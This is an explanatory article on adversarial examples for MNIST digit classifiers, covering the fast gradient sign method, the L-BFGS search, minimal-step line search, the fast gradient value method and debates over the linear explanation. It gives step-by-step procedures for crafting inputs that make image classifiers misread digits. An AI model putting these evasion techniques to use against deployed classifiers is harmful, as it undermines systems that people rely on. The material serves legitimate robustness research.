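# Fast gradient sign adversarial examples on MNIST and the perceptual similarity score that judges them

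## What is an adversarial digit, and why does it matter whether the change is visible?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still reads it correctly. An adversarial digit is an adversarial example made from a picture of a handwritten numeral, such as a 9 that anyone would read as a 9 but a neural network labels as a 4. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". Security researchers treat such inputs as a form of evasion. The subject is still current, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists evasion among its keywords.

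### The digits and the network

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset built from older NIST collections of handwriting by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It holds 70,000 greyscale images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. According to the dataset notes in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), each image measures 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The makers of MNIST started from black-and-white scans, shrank each numeral to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and centred it in the larger field. Because the numeral fits inside this box, at least 384 of the 784 pixels are background, so a method that alters every pixel makes much of its change there.

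MNIST's creators assembled 60,000 test images, but only 10,000 came into general use. The other 50,000 disappeared until *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed them. By then hundreds of publications had reported results on the same 10,000 digits, and some of the reported progress may have been overfitting to them. This matters most when two networks differ in accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, as in some of the training experiments with adversarial digits.

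LeNet, the classifier in most of the experiments, is a small convolutional network that Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed for reading handwritten characters. The version used here ships with Caffe, a deep learning framework from the Berkeley group BAIR, and BAIR's *Training LeNet on MNIST with Caffe* describes each layer. The first layer, a convolution, slides 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A pooling layer then shrinks every map by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. A second convolution and a second pooling layer repeat the process on these maps. The next layer has 500 units, each connected to everything in the layer before, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The last layer combines their outputs into ten numbers, one for each digit.

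The network is very good at classifying ordinary digits. Training takes 10,000 steps of 64 images each, and in BAIR's sample run the finished network classified 98.97% of the test digits correctly. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) trained three LeNets with the settings that come with Caffe, and these misclassified 0.937% of the test digits on average.

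### Scores, loss and gradient

The network's ten outputs are the class scores, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose, for illustration, that "nine" scores 6, "four" scores 4 and the other eight digits score 0. Softmax gives "nine" a probability of 0.87 and "four" a probability of 0.12.

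The loss measures how badly the network does on one image. For LeNet, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the image above really is a 9, the loss is −ln 0.87, or about 0.14. Suppose someone alters the image slightly, so that the score for "nine" drops to 4.5 and the score for "four" rises to 5. The probability of "nine" falls to 0.365, the loss rises to 1.01, and the network classifies the image as a 4.

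The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels tells the attacker which pixels to alter. It is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. If the number for a pixel is 0.002 per grey level, brightening the pixel by 10 levels adds roughly 0.02 to the loss. If the number is −0.002, darkening the pixel by 10 levels also adds roughly 0.02. These figures are approximate because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and the slope can change further away.

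Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes all 784 entries of the gradient in one pass from the loss back through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to find how the loss depends on the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss. The attacker needs access to the network's internals, or at least to those of a similar network.

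### The size of a change

Subtracting the original image from the altered one leaves a list of 784 differences, the perturbation. A norm boils that list down to a single number for its size. Two norms recur throughout the literature:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: square every difference, add the squares, take the square root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, whether up or down.

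If the pixels of a three-pixel image change by 3, 4 and 0 grey levels, the L2 norm of the change is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, and the L∞ norm is 4. If the third pixel also changes by 4, the L2 norm rises to √41, about 6.4, while the L∞ norm stays at 4. On a full MNIST digit, changing one pixel by 4 levels and changing all 784 by 4 levels both give an L∞ norm of 4, but the L2 norms are 4 and 112.

Neither norm depends on where the 784 pixel differences are in the image, so a scatter of grey specks and a solid extra stroke can have the same norms even though they look nothing alike.

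The papers also use two pixel scales. Szegedy and colleagues put black at 0 and white at 1, while Rozsa and colleagues use whole grey levels from 0 to 255. Multiplying by 255 converts pixel values and both norms from the first scale to the second, so a change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, and one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. Caffe's LeNet divides by 256 instead, but the difference is too small to matter here.

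### How Szegedy and colleagues found them

The original method searches for an adversarial example by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the task is to find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm for which the network labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1.

An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising

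c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the loss against the wrong label l, so it falls as the network's output shifts towards l. The constant c sets the balance between the two, and the method searches over values of c for a small perturbation that still produces the wrong label.

L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, did the minimising. It uses earlier gradients to estimate how the function curves and chooses its next step accordingly. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) points out that the algorithm needs extra memory for its curvature estimates and may have to evaluate the function many times to settle the length of one step. Each solution also covers only one image, one wrong label and one value of c. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) partly attributes how little anyone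 had been able to experiment with training on such images to the amount of computation required.

Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could find a nearby adversarial example for every sample and every network they studied. For MNIST, they measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm of the change divided by 28 (the square root of 784). The table gives the average distortion at which each network's accuracy fell to zero, and the last column gives the same figure multiplied by 255.

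| Network | Ordinary test error | Distortion (0–1 scale) | Distortion (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 | 26 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

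Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. None of these networks is convolutional, so the figures do not apply directly to LeNet.

The direction of a change matters far more than its size in fooling a network. Adversarial distortion completely defeated the two networks with hidden layers, but random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the size of that distortion, gave both an error rate of 0%. Even at 0.3, their error rates were only 5% and 4.3%.

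Even when a perturbation has the right direction, its size affects how many errors it causes. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training data, then tested the second on adversarial digits made for the first. The second network misclassified 5.9% of them at a distortion of 0.062, and 43% when they scaled the same perturbations up to 0.1. Any sensible definition of an adversarial example therefore needs a limit on the change, because an attacker who did not care how the digit looked could keep enlarging the perturbation until no digit remained.

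### Seeing the change and reading the digit

The early papers stated such a limit only in words. Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations "imperceptible" and printed examples, but reported no experiment in which people tried to tell altered images from originals. Minimising the L2 norm cannot replace such a test because, as Rozsa and colleagues point out, the perturbation with the smallest norm may still be quite perceptible in some images.

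"Imperceptible" describes changes to photographs much better than changes to digits. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065. If they measured it the same way as for MNIST, that is under 2 grey levels per pixel, against 15 or more for the digits. A digit's flat black background also has no texture to mask a change. When Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the earlier work, they wrote that the differences were indistinguishable to the human eye "on some datasets", and named only ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

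"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" begins its argument that classifiers should ignore small changes with the limited precision of image files. A file that stores 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no reason to react to a smaller change. Yet the paper's MNIST experiment changes pixels by 0.25, about 64 times as much. Increasing a black background pixel by that amount turns it dark grey. Applied to every pixel, the change has a root mean square of 0.25, about four times the distortion that L-BFGS needed for the networks with hidden layers.

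Goodfellow and colleagues justified the larger step on different grounds. They argued in a footnote that MNIST images are "essentially binary", since each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and that people can read the altered digits "without difficulty". That is probably right, though they gave no experiment to support it. But a person may read a digit without difficulty and still see at a glance that it has been altered.

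The literature often fails to separate whether a change is *visible*, meaning that a person can notice it, from whether the digit is still *legible*, meaning that a person reads it correctly. As a contrast to adversarial digits, Szegedy and colleagues covered digits in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range. They described the results as hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. These digits are visibly altered and barely legible, so when a network gets one wrong, a person could easily make the same mistake.

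An adversarial digit must by definition be legible, because an illegible digit has no correct answer for the network to get wrong. The case for requiring the change to be invisible is weaker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* reports a search that found no compelling example of a real product or service in which an attacker would have to use an indistinguishable change. A subtler change often helps an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but an attacker who cannot manage one can usually use a cruder change instead.

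Rozsa and colleagues take a position between the two. They would allow noticeable changes as long as the altered image remains a plausible view of the same thing. In their example of a face verification system with a human operator, the operator accepts a photograph that looks different from the one on file because it was taken from a new angle. If the face is stretched out of proportion or buried in noise, the operator will probably suspect a problem even while recognising the person. Likewise, a 9 shifted one pixel to the left is still an ordinary 9, but a 9 on a mottled grey background may look wrong even if it is perfectly legible.

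A standard like that needs a measure of how visible a change is. Without one, two attack methods are hard to compare, since either can raise its success rate by making larger changes. The L2 and L∞ norms are poor measures of visibility because even a harmless one-pixel shift of the digit produces large differences along every stroke.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGS) as an alternative to L-BFGS that needs less computation. FGS computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Rozsa and colleagues proposed the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS), which aligns the altered digit with the original and then rates how closely the two match in brightness, contrast and pattern, with 1 for an identical pair.

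## How does the fast gradient sign method make a classifier misread a digit?

The fast gradient sign method (FGS) adds one perturbation, η, to the whole image:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the network's loss on the correct label, ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the 784 pixels, and ε is the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so each pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly ε, or stays the same if its gradient is zero.

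### Where the formula comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to raise the loss as far as possible but may change each pixel by at most ε, which is a limit on the L∞ norm. The loss is a complicated function of the pixels, so they linearised it, which means replacing it with a straight-line approximation around the original image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g₇₈₄η₇₈₄

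Here gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i, and ηᵢ is the change to that pixel. J(x) is fixed, so the attacker only needs to maximise the sum. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The best allowed change is +ε when gᵢ is positive and −ε when it is negative. Each pixel then adds ε|gᵢ| to the predicted loss, for a total rise of ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. As long as the approximation holds, no other perturbation within the limit can raise the loss more.

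Suppose an image has only three pixels, with gradient entries of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.001, and that ε is 0.25. FGS changes the pixels by +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.001), or about 0.175. The third pixel contributes almost nothing to this rise, but FGS changes it as much as the first because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. An FGS perturbation can therefore change the empty background of a digit as much as the strokes. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes, so the perturbation that most increases the predicted loss is proportional to the gradient. The fast gradient value method (FGV) uses this kind of perturbation.

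### The procedure

To attack one digit, the attacker takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the network (the forward pass) and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backpropagation from the loss back to the pixels (the backward pass) to get the 784 entries of the gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply the signs by ε.
5. Add the result to the image.

This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, about as much computation as training the network on one image. FGS alters the image using whatever ε the attacker picks and doesn't check the result, so the network may still classify the digit correctly. The basic method lowers the probability of the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong digit, and the network outputs whichever digit then has the highest score.

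The choice of ε involves a trade-off. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, note that a larger ε makes a misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect. (The formula printed in their report leaves out the sign function, so anyone who copies it gets a different attack.)

Their software can also clip the result, moving any pixel outside the valid range back to the nearest end of it. Clipping matters on MNIST because so many pixels are already at one end of the range. If FGS subtracts 0.25 from a black background pixel, clipping returns it to black, but if FGS adds 0.25, the pixel turns dark grey. The background of a clipped FGS digit is therefore a patchwork of black and dark grey, and the purely white parts of the strokes can only get darker.

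### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and chooses a class by the score's sign. Suppose a positive score means 3 and a negative score means 7. For a picture of a 3, the loss rises as the score falls, so FGS darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. FGS therefore adds the same perturbation to every 3 and the opposite one to every 7. Because the score is a linear function of the pixels, the straight-line approximation does not weaken the attack, and FGS finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit.

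Suppose a classifier has 784 weights, one per pixel, with an average size of 0.05, and the attack changes each pixel by 0.25. Each change lowers the score for "three" by 0.25 times the size of that pixel's weight, which is 0.0125 on average. Together, the 784 changes lower the score by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. If the score was 5 before the attack, it falls to −4.8, and the probability of "three" falls from 0.993 to 0.008.

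Suppose that the attacker still changes every pixel by 0.25 but tosses a coin for each sign, and that all the weights are equal in size. Each pixel still shifts the score by 0.0125, but about half the shifts are up and half are down, so most of them cancel. The typical total shift (the standard deviation) is 0.0125 × √784, or 0.35. A score of 5 would usually stay between 4.3 and 5.7, and the classifier would still read the digit as a 3.

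The two perturbations have the same L∞ norm (0.25) and L2 norm (7). FGS is 28 times as effective because it gets the signs right, and 28 is the square root of the number of pixels, 784. The advantage is smaller when the weights differ in size, because a few large weights then dominate both totals. This may also explain why random noise did so little harm to the networks of Szegedy and colleagues, although not all of those networks were linear.

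Goodfellow and colleagues generalized the argument, showing that FGS shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. The shift grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They compared this to "accidental steganography," in which the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights, even when much stronger signals are present.

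### Results at a step of 0.25

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier on MNIST in 2014, all with ε = 0.25. None of the classifiers in the table had been trained on adversarial digits.

| Classifier | How it works | Error on FGS digits |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | Ten weighted sums of the pixels, one per digit | 99.9% |
| Logistic regression, 3s and 7s only | One weighted sum of the pixels | 99% |
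| Multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine | Learns a model of the digits themselves as well as their labels | 97.5% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | Combines the outputs of twelve networks | 91.1% |
| Maxout network | Hidden units that each pass on the largest of several weighted sums | 89.4% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | Responds only to images close to a learned centre for each class | 55.4% |

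On unaltered digits, the logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% and the Boltzmann machine 0.88%, so the attack causes almost all of the errors on altered digits.

The last three rows test possible remedies. An ensemble of twelve networks, which might have averaged out the quirks of each, did no better than a single maxout network. Its error rate fell only to 87.9% when the attack targeted just one member. The RBF network did better but still misread more than half of the digits.

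The classifiers also differed in their confidence when they were wrong. Average confidence on mistakes was 97.6% for the maxout network, 79.3% for the softmax classifier and 1.2% for the RBF network, whose average on ordinary test digits was 60.6%. A softmax over ten digits always gives its top answer at least 10%, so the RBF outputs evidently do not have to add up to 1. Ignoring low-confidence answers would therefore have filtered out most of the RBF network's mistakes but few of the maxout network's. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, because a digit has to lie close to a centre to count as a match.

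A step of 0.25, or 64 grey levels, may be far larger than some of the digits needed, so these error rates do not measure how hard each classifier is to fool. Comparing that would require searching for the smallest ε that makes each one misread each digit.

### Class scores as the step grows

Goodfellow and colleagues tested other step sizes on a single picture of a 4, using a maxout network with no adversarial training. They computed the FGS direction once, moved the image along it by varying amounts, and plotted the ten class scores (the inputs to softmax) against ε. Negative values of ε move the image the opposite way.

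The score for "four" is the highest only in a narrow range of ε around the original image. Once ε is large enough in the direction that raises the loss, a wrong digit scores highest, and the network stays wrong over a wide, unbroken range. The scores change almost linearly with ε, so they keep getting more extreme. At the far end of the range, the network is very confident about images that no longer look like any digit.

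The unbroken range of ε counts against an earlier explanation. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but have zero probability of being drawn at random from the reals. If so, the network's answer should switch back and forth between right and wrong as ε grows, but in the plot it becomes wrong and stays wrong. An attacker therefore does not need to find an exact point and can use any direction that raises the loss, provided the step is large enough.

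A maxout network consists of weighted sums and maximums, so its scores along any straight path must consist of straight segments. The straightness of the lines is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The plot adds that the segments appear long and the bends gentle, at least for this one digit on one network.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers had previously blamed extreme non-linearity, perhaps combined with overfitting, but a purely linear model fails just as badly. Designers build modern networks to behave linearly because this makes them easier to train, though on this view it also makes them easier to fool. Rectified linear units, such as those in LeNet, pass on positive values unchanged. Even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, mostly operate in the nearly straight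 middle of the curve.

The explanation also accounts for transfer, in which a digit made to fool one network fools another as well. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial digits with a maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The maxout network and the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both were wrong, and the maxout and RBF networks did so in 54.3% of such cases.

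This fits the theory, since the softmax classifier is linear and the RBF network is not. But 54.3% is still high agreement for a model that is supposed to work differently. The RBF network also gave the same answer as the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possible reason for the agreement is that some digits look alike. Almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

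They also fed the classifiers images of pure Gaussian noise and counted any answer with a probability above 0.5 as an error. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images and an RBF network on none. A linear score grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data, so the theory predicts confident errors on noise. It is less clear why the softmax classifier, the most linear of the three, had an error rate of only 59.8%.

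### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the basis of the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The shift εmn grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. Tanay and Griffin reasoned that the ratio of the two, which is what matters, stays constant.

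Tanay and Griffin checked whether having more pixels makes the attack easier by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51. They added a little noise to both sets and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They then moved the digits along the weight vector until the classifiers got 99% of the test digits wrong. This took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by 28 and by 200 gives a root mean square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, so the extra pixels made the attack only slightly easier.

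They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. In one class of images the right half is black, in the other it is white, and in both the left half is random noise. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to at least mid-grey, and then a person would also say that the image lies between the classes. Tanay and Griffin admit that the example is artificial, but it shows that linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples.

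Tanay and Griffin's last objection concerns how visible the perturbation is. In the best-known FGS example, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, with a step of one grey level, and the perturbation looked like fine-grained noise. Their attack on logistic regression used a step of 64 grey levels, and they wrote that its pattern had no recognisable connection with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed because the weights closely resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, so the attack partly erases one digit and draws the other. If they are right, the failure of linear models on MNIST does little to explain why deep networks fail on photographs.

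Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. A boundary can separate the training images perfectly and still tilt along directions in which those images hardly vary, because the tilt does not affect accuracy. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every ordinary image, so a linear classifier can give them almost any weight without making a mistake until FGS changes them all at once. Tanay and Griffin found that stronger regularisation, which discourages unnecessary weights, removed the strongest adversarial examples from their linear classifiers.

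### Proofs for random networks

Extra pixels help the attacker only if the effect of the attack grows faster than the ordinary score. The effect grows in proportion to n, the number of pixels. In the enlarged digits, the weights follow the shapes of the numerals, so the pixels' contributions mostly reinforce each other and the score also grows in proportion to n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the contributions largely cancel and the score grows only in proportion to √n, which gives the attacker an advantage of √n.

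Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved results for this second case in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, which stud«networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They scaled the input to length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With high probability, the score and the length of its gradient are then both around 1 in size. They also showed that the gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. A single step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to flip the sign of the score, and the step's size relative to the input shrinks as 1/√d. For 784 pixels, that is 1/28, or 3.6%, multiplied by a constant.

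Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis, but their proof does not cover networks whose width grows exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this restriction and extended the result to deeper networks and many more types of unit. Their proof requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the image.

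Both proofs measure the perturbation by its L2 norm and step along the gradient rather than its sign, so they do not cover FGS exactly. A bigger limitation is that they assume random weights, as in an untrained network. Montanari and Wu mention a result for trained two-layer networks, but it covers at most √d training examples. For MNIST that limit is 28 images, while the full training set has 60,000.

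### Measuring linearity in trained networks

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested the assumption on trained networks. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, and at that point the slope can change. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds every such point along a straight line between two images. They used it to count the linear pieces between an original image and a misclassified FGS version and, for comparison, between the original and a copy with a random perturbation of the same size.

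If the original and the adversarial image lay in the same linear region, there would be only one piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many, and usually more along the FGS direction than along the random one. For a normally trained network on MNIST, the median ratio of FGS pieces to random pieces was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the median was 1.78. The MNIST result is less decisive because the FGS direction had no more pieces than the random one for about a quarter of the digits.

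Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the step, because many pieces with nearly equal slopes would still be consistent with the linear explanation. The gradients differed by more than 250% on average, so the straight-line approximation behind the FGS formula describes these networks poorly over the length of a step.

They also examined networks trained to resist attack. If too much linearity were the problem, these networks should be less linear than ordinary ones. Networks trained with a method called DiffAI were more linear. On MNIST, an ordinary network had about three times as many pieces along the FGS direction as a DiffAI network. Networks trained with a second method, based on projected gradient descent (PGD), had fewer pieces than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 but slightly more on MNIST.

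FGS can work on a network that is far from linear. Its derivation assumes that the loss changes linearly along the step, but the attack succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the end, however much the slope varied on the way. The high error rates at ε = 0.25 therefore support the linear explanation less strongly than Goodfellow and colleagues thought. Comparing the actual scores with the straight-line prediction tests linearity more directly. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It tracks the score of the true class along the FGS direction and treats a prediction error near zero as a sign of strong local linearity.

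PGD repeats the FGS step several times with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. On a two-class linear model this would gain nothing, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere and FGS already finds the worst perturbation. On real networks, PGD is more effective than FGS. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites this as a weakness of the linear theory and a sign that local non-linearity matters.

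### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition is a major cause, and perhaps the main one. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and a change that slightly activates many of them can add up to a large error. This resembles the εmn argument, with overlapping features in place of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this kind of overlap.

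In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition. It is therefore still unclear whether superposition makes the larger network vulnerable or just changes along with something else that does.

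Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change can move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust.

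The evidence from trained networks is a correlation, and it comes from photographs rather than digits. The account also faces a difficulty that Montanari and Wu raised about earlier arguments from high-dimensional geometry. Such arguments can explain why every image has an adversarial example nearby, but not why a single gradient is enough to find one.

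## How is the smallest change that fools the classifier found?

A fixed FGS step, such as the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used, changes some digits far more than necessary and leaves others correctly classified. Rozsa and colleagues use the signs of the gradient only as a direction. They compute it once for each digit, then search along it for the smallest step that makes the network misclassify the digit. The altered digit at that step is the minimal adversarial for that direction.

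Like random noise, small random distortions rarely fool the network. Rozsa and colleagues used InfiMNIST, a program that applies small distortions and noise, to produce a million variations of MNIST digits. Their three LeNets misclassified only about 2.2% of them.

### Line search and binary search

The search takes growing steps until the label changes, then narrows down where the change happened:

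1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the original digit and keep the sign of each entry.
2. Multiply the signs by a small step, add the result to the digit, and run the altered digit through the network.
3. If the answer is still correct, go back to the original digit and try a larger step.
4. When the answer is wrong, take the interval between the last step that left it correct and the step that changed it.
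5. Test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half that has a correct answer at its lower end and a wrong one at its upper end, and repeat until the ends are one grey level apart.

Rozsa and colleagues say that the steps increase, but not by how much. Suppose that each step is twice the last, and that the network first misreads a particular digit at a step of 45 grey levels. The search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The network is right at 32 and wrong at 64, so the smallest successful step is one of the 32 values from 33 to 64. Each further test halves the number of candidates, and five tests leave only one:

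| Test | Step | Network's answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Wrong | 32 to 48 |
| 2 | 40 | Correct | 40 to 48 |
| 3 | 44 | Correct | 44 to 48 |
| 4 | 46 | Wrong | 44 to 46 |
| 5 | 45 | Wrong | 44 to 45 |

The whole search takes 12 forward passes, on top of the forward and backward pass that produced the gradient.

Rozsa and colleagues count a digit that the search finds as adversarial only if its PASS also reaches a threshold, which excludes digits that have changed too visibly.

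### Whole grey levels and clipping

Rozsa and colleagues keep every pixel at a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can save the altered digit as an ordinary image file without rounding that might stop it from fooling the classifier. The binary search can also stop when it reaches two adjacent whole numbers, such as 44 and 45, because no FGS step lies between them.

Clipping pixels to this range reduces how much a step changes the image. Without clipping, an FGS step of 45 would move all 784 pixels by 45 levels, for an L2 norm of 45 × 28 = 1,260. But if 300 pixels are black and have a negative gradient sign, only the other 484 change, and the L2 norm is at most 45 × 22 = 990.

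Even with clipping, the FGS step raises the predicted loss as much as any change within the L∞ limit can. Each pixel adds to the predicted loss separately, and an attacker does best to leave a black pixel with a negative gradient black, as clipping does. The predicted rise is smaller than the formula without clipping gives.

Clipping also sets an upper limit on the search, because any step larger than 255 gives the same image as a step of 255. At that step, every pixel with a positive gradient becomes white and every pixel with a negative gradient becomes black, whatever its original value.

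### When the search finds nothing

*Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) describes two ways a search can fail: either the direction is exactly zero at every pixel, or no step within the range of pixel values changes the label.

If no FGS step changes the label, the network still gives the original answer even at a step of 255, where little remains of the digit except the signs of its gradient. This can happen because the score of the correct class may stop falling, or start to rise again, as the step grows. The network has resisted the attack in only this one direction, and a small change in another direction may still fool it.

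A zero gradient gives the search no direction to follow. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten class scores. The weight for the correct class is its probability minus 1, and the weight for each wrong class is its probability. When the network is very confident in the correct class, that class has a probability close to 1 and all ten weights are close to 0. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that limited numerical precision can then make the gradient exactly zero. With 32-bit numbers, this requires the correct class's score to be roughly 100 higher than every other score.

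Confidence of this kind has little to do with robustness. Multiplying all ten scores by 1,000 makes the network much more confident but changes none of its answers, so the same altered images still fool it. Croce and Hein found an example among defences for CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. PGD, the repeated version of FGS, left one network with an accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided the network's scores by a million, the same attack cut its accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size cut it to 2.5%. A zero gradient is therefore a failure of the attack rather than a strength of the network.

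### Why there may be a nearer wrong answer

Even a successful search can miss a smaller step on the same line. Binary search relies on the answer changing only once within the interval. Suppose the network misreads the digit at steps 36 to 38, reads it correctly from 39 to 44, and misreads it again from 45 onwards. The five tests in the table would give the same results, and the search would return 45 instead of 36. The growing steps can also jump over a narrow range of errors.

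How often this happens is unclear. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no such switching, but they plotted only one digit. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many changes of slope, which would allow switching, though a change of slope need not change the label. On a network as small as LeNet, an attacker can find out by testing all 255 steps, which takes about as many forward passes as four training batches of 64 images.

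A more serious limitation is that the search covers only one line, whose direction comes from the gradient at the original digit. If the gradient changes along that line, a path that turns may reach a misclassified image with a smaller change to the digit. The distance to the minimal adversarial example is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

### The fast gradient value method

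FGV, which Rozsa and colleagues proposed, follows the gradient itself:

η = c · ∇ₓJ

Rozsa and colleagues argued that pixels with larger gradients should change more if the aim is to raise the loss with little distortion. Each pixel now changes by its gradient times a multiplier c, and the search is for the smallest c that changes the label.

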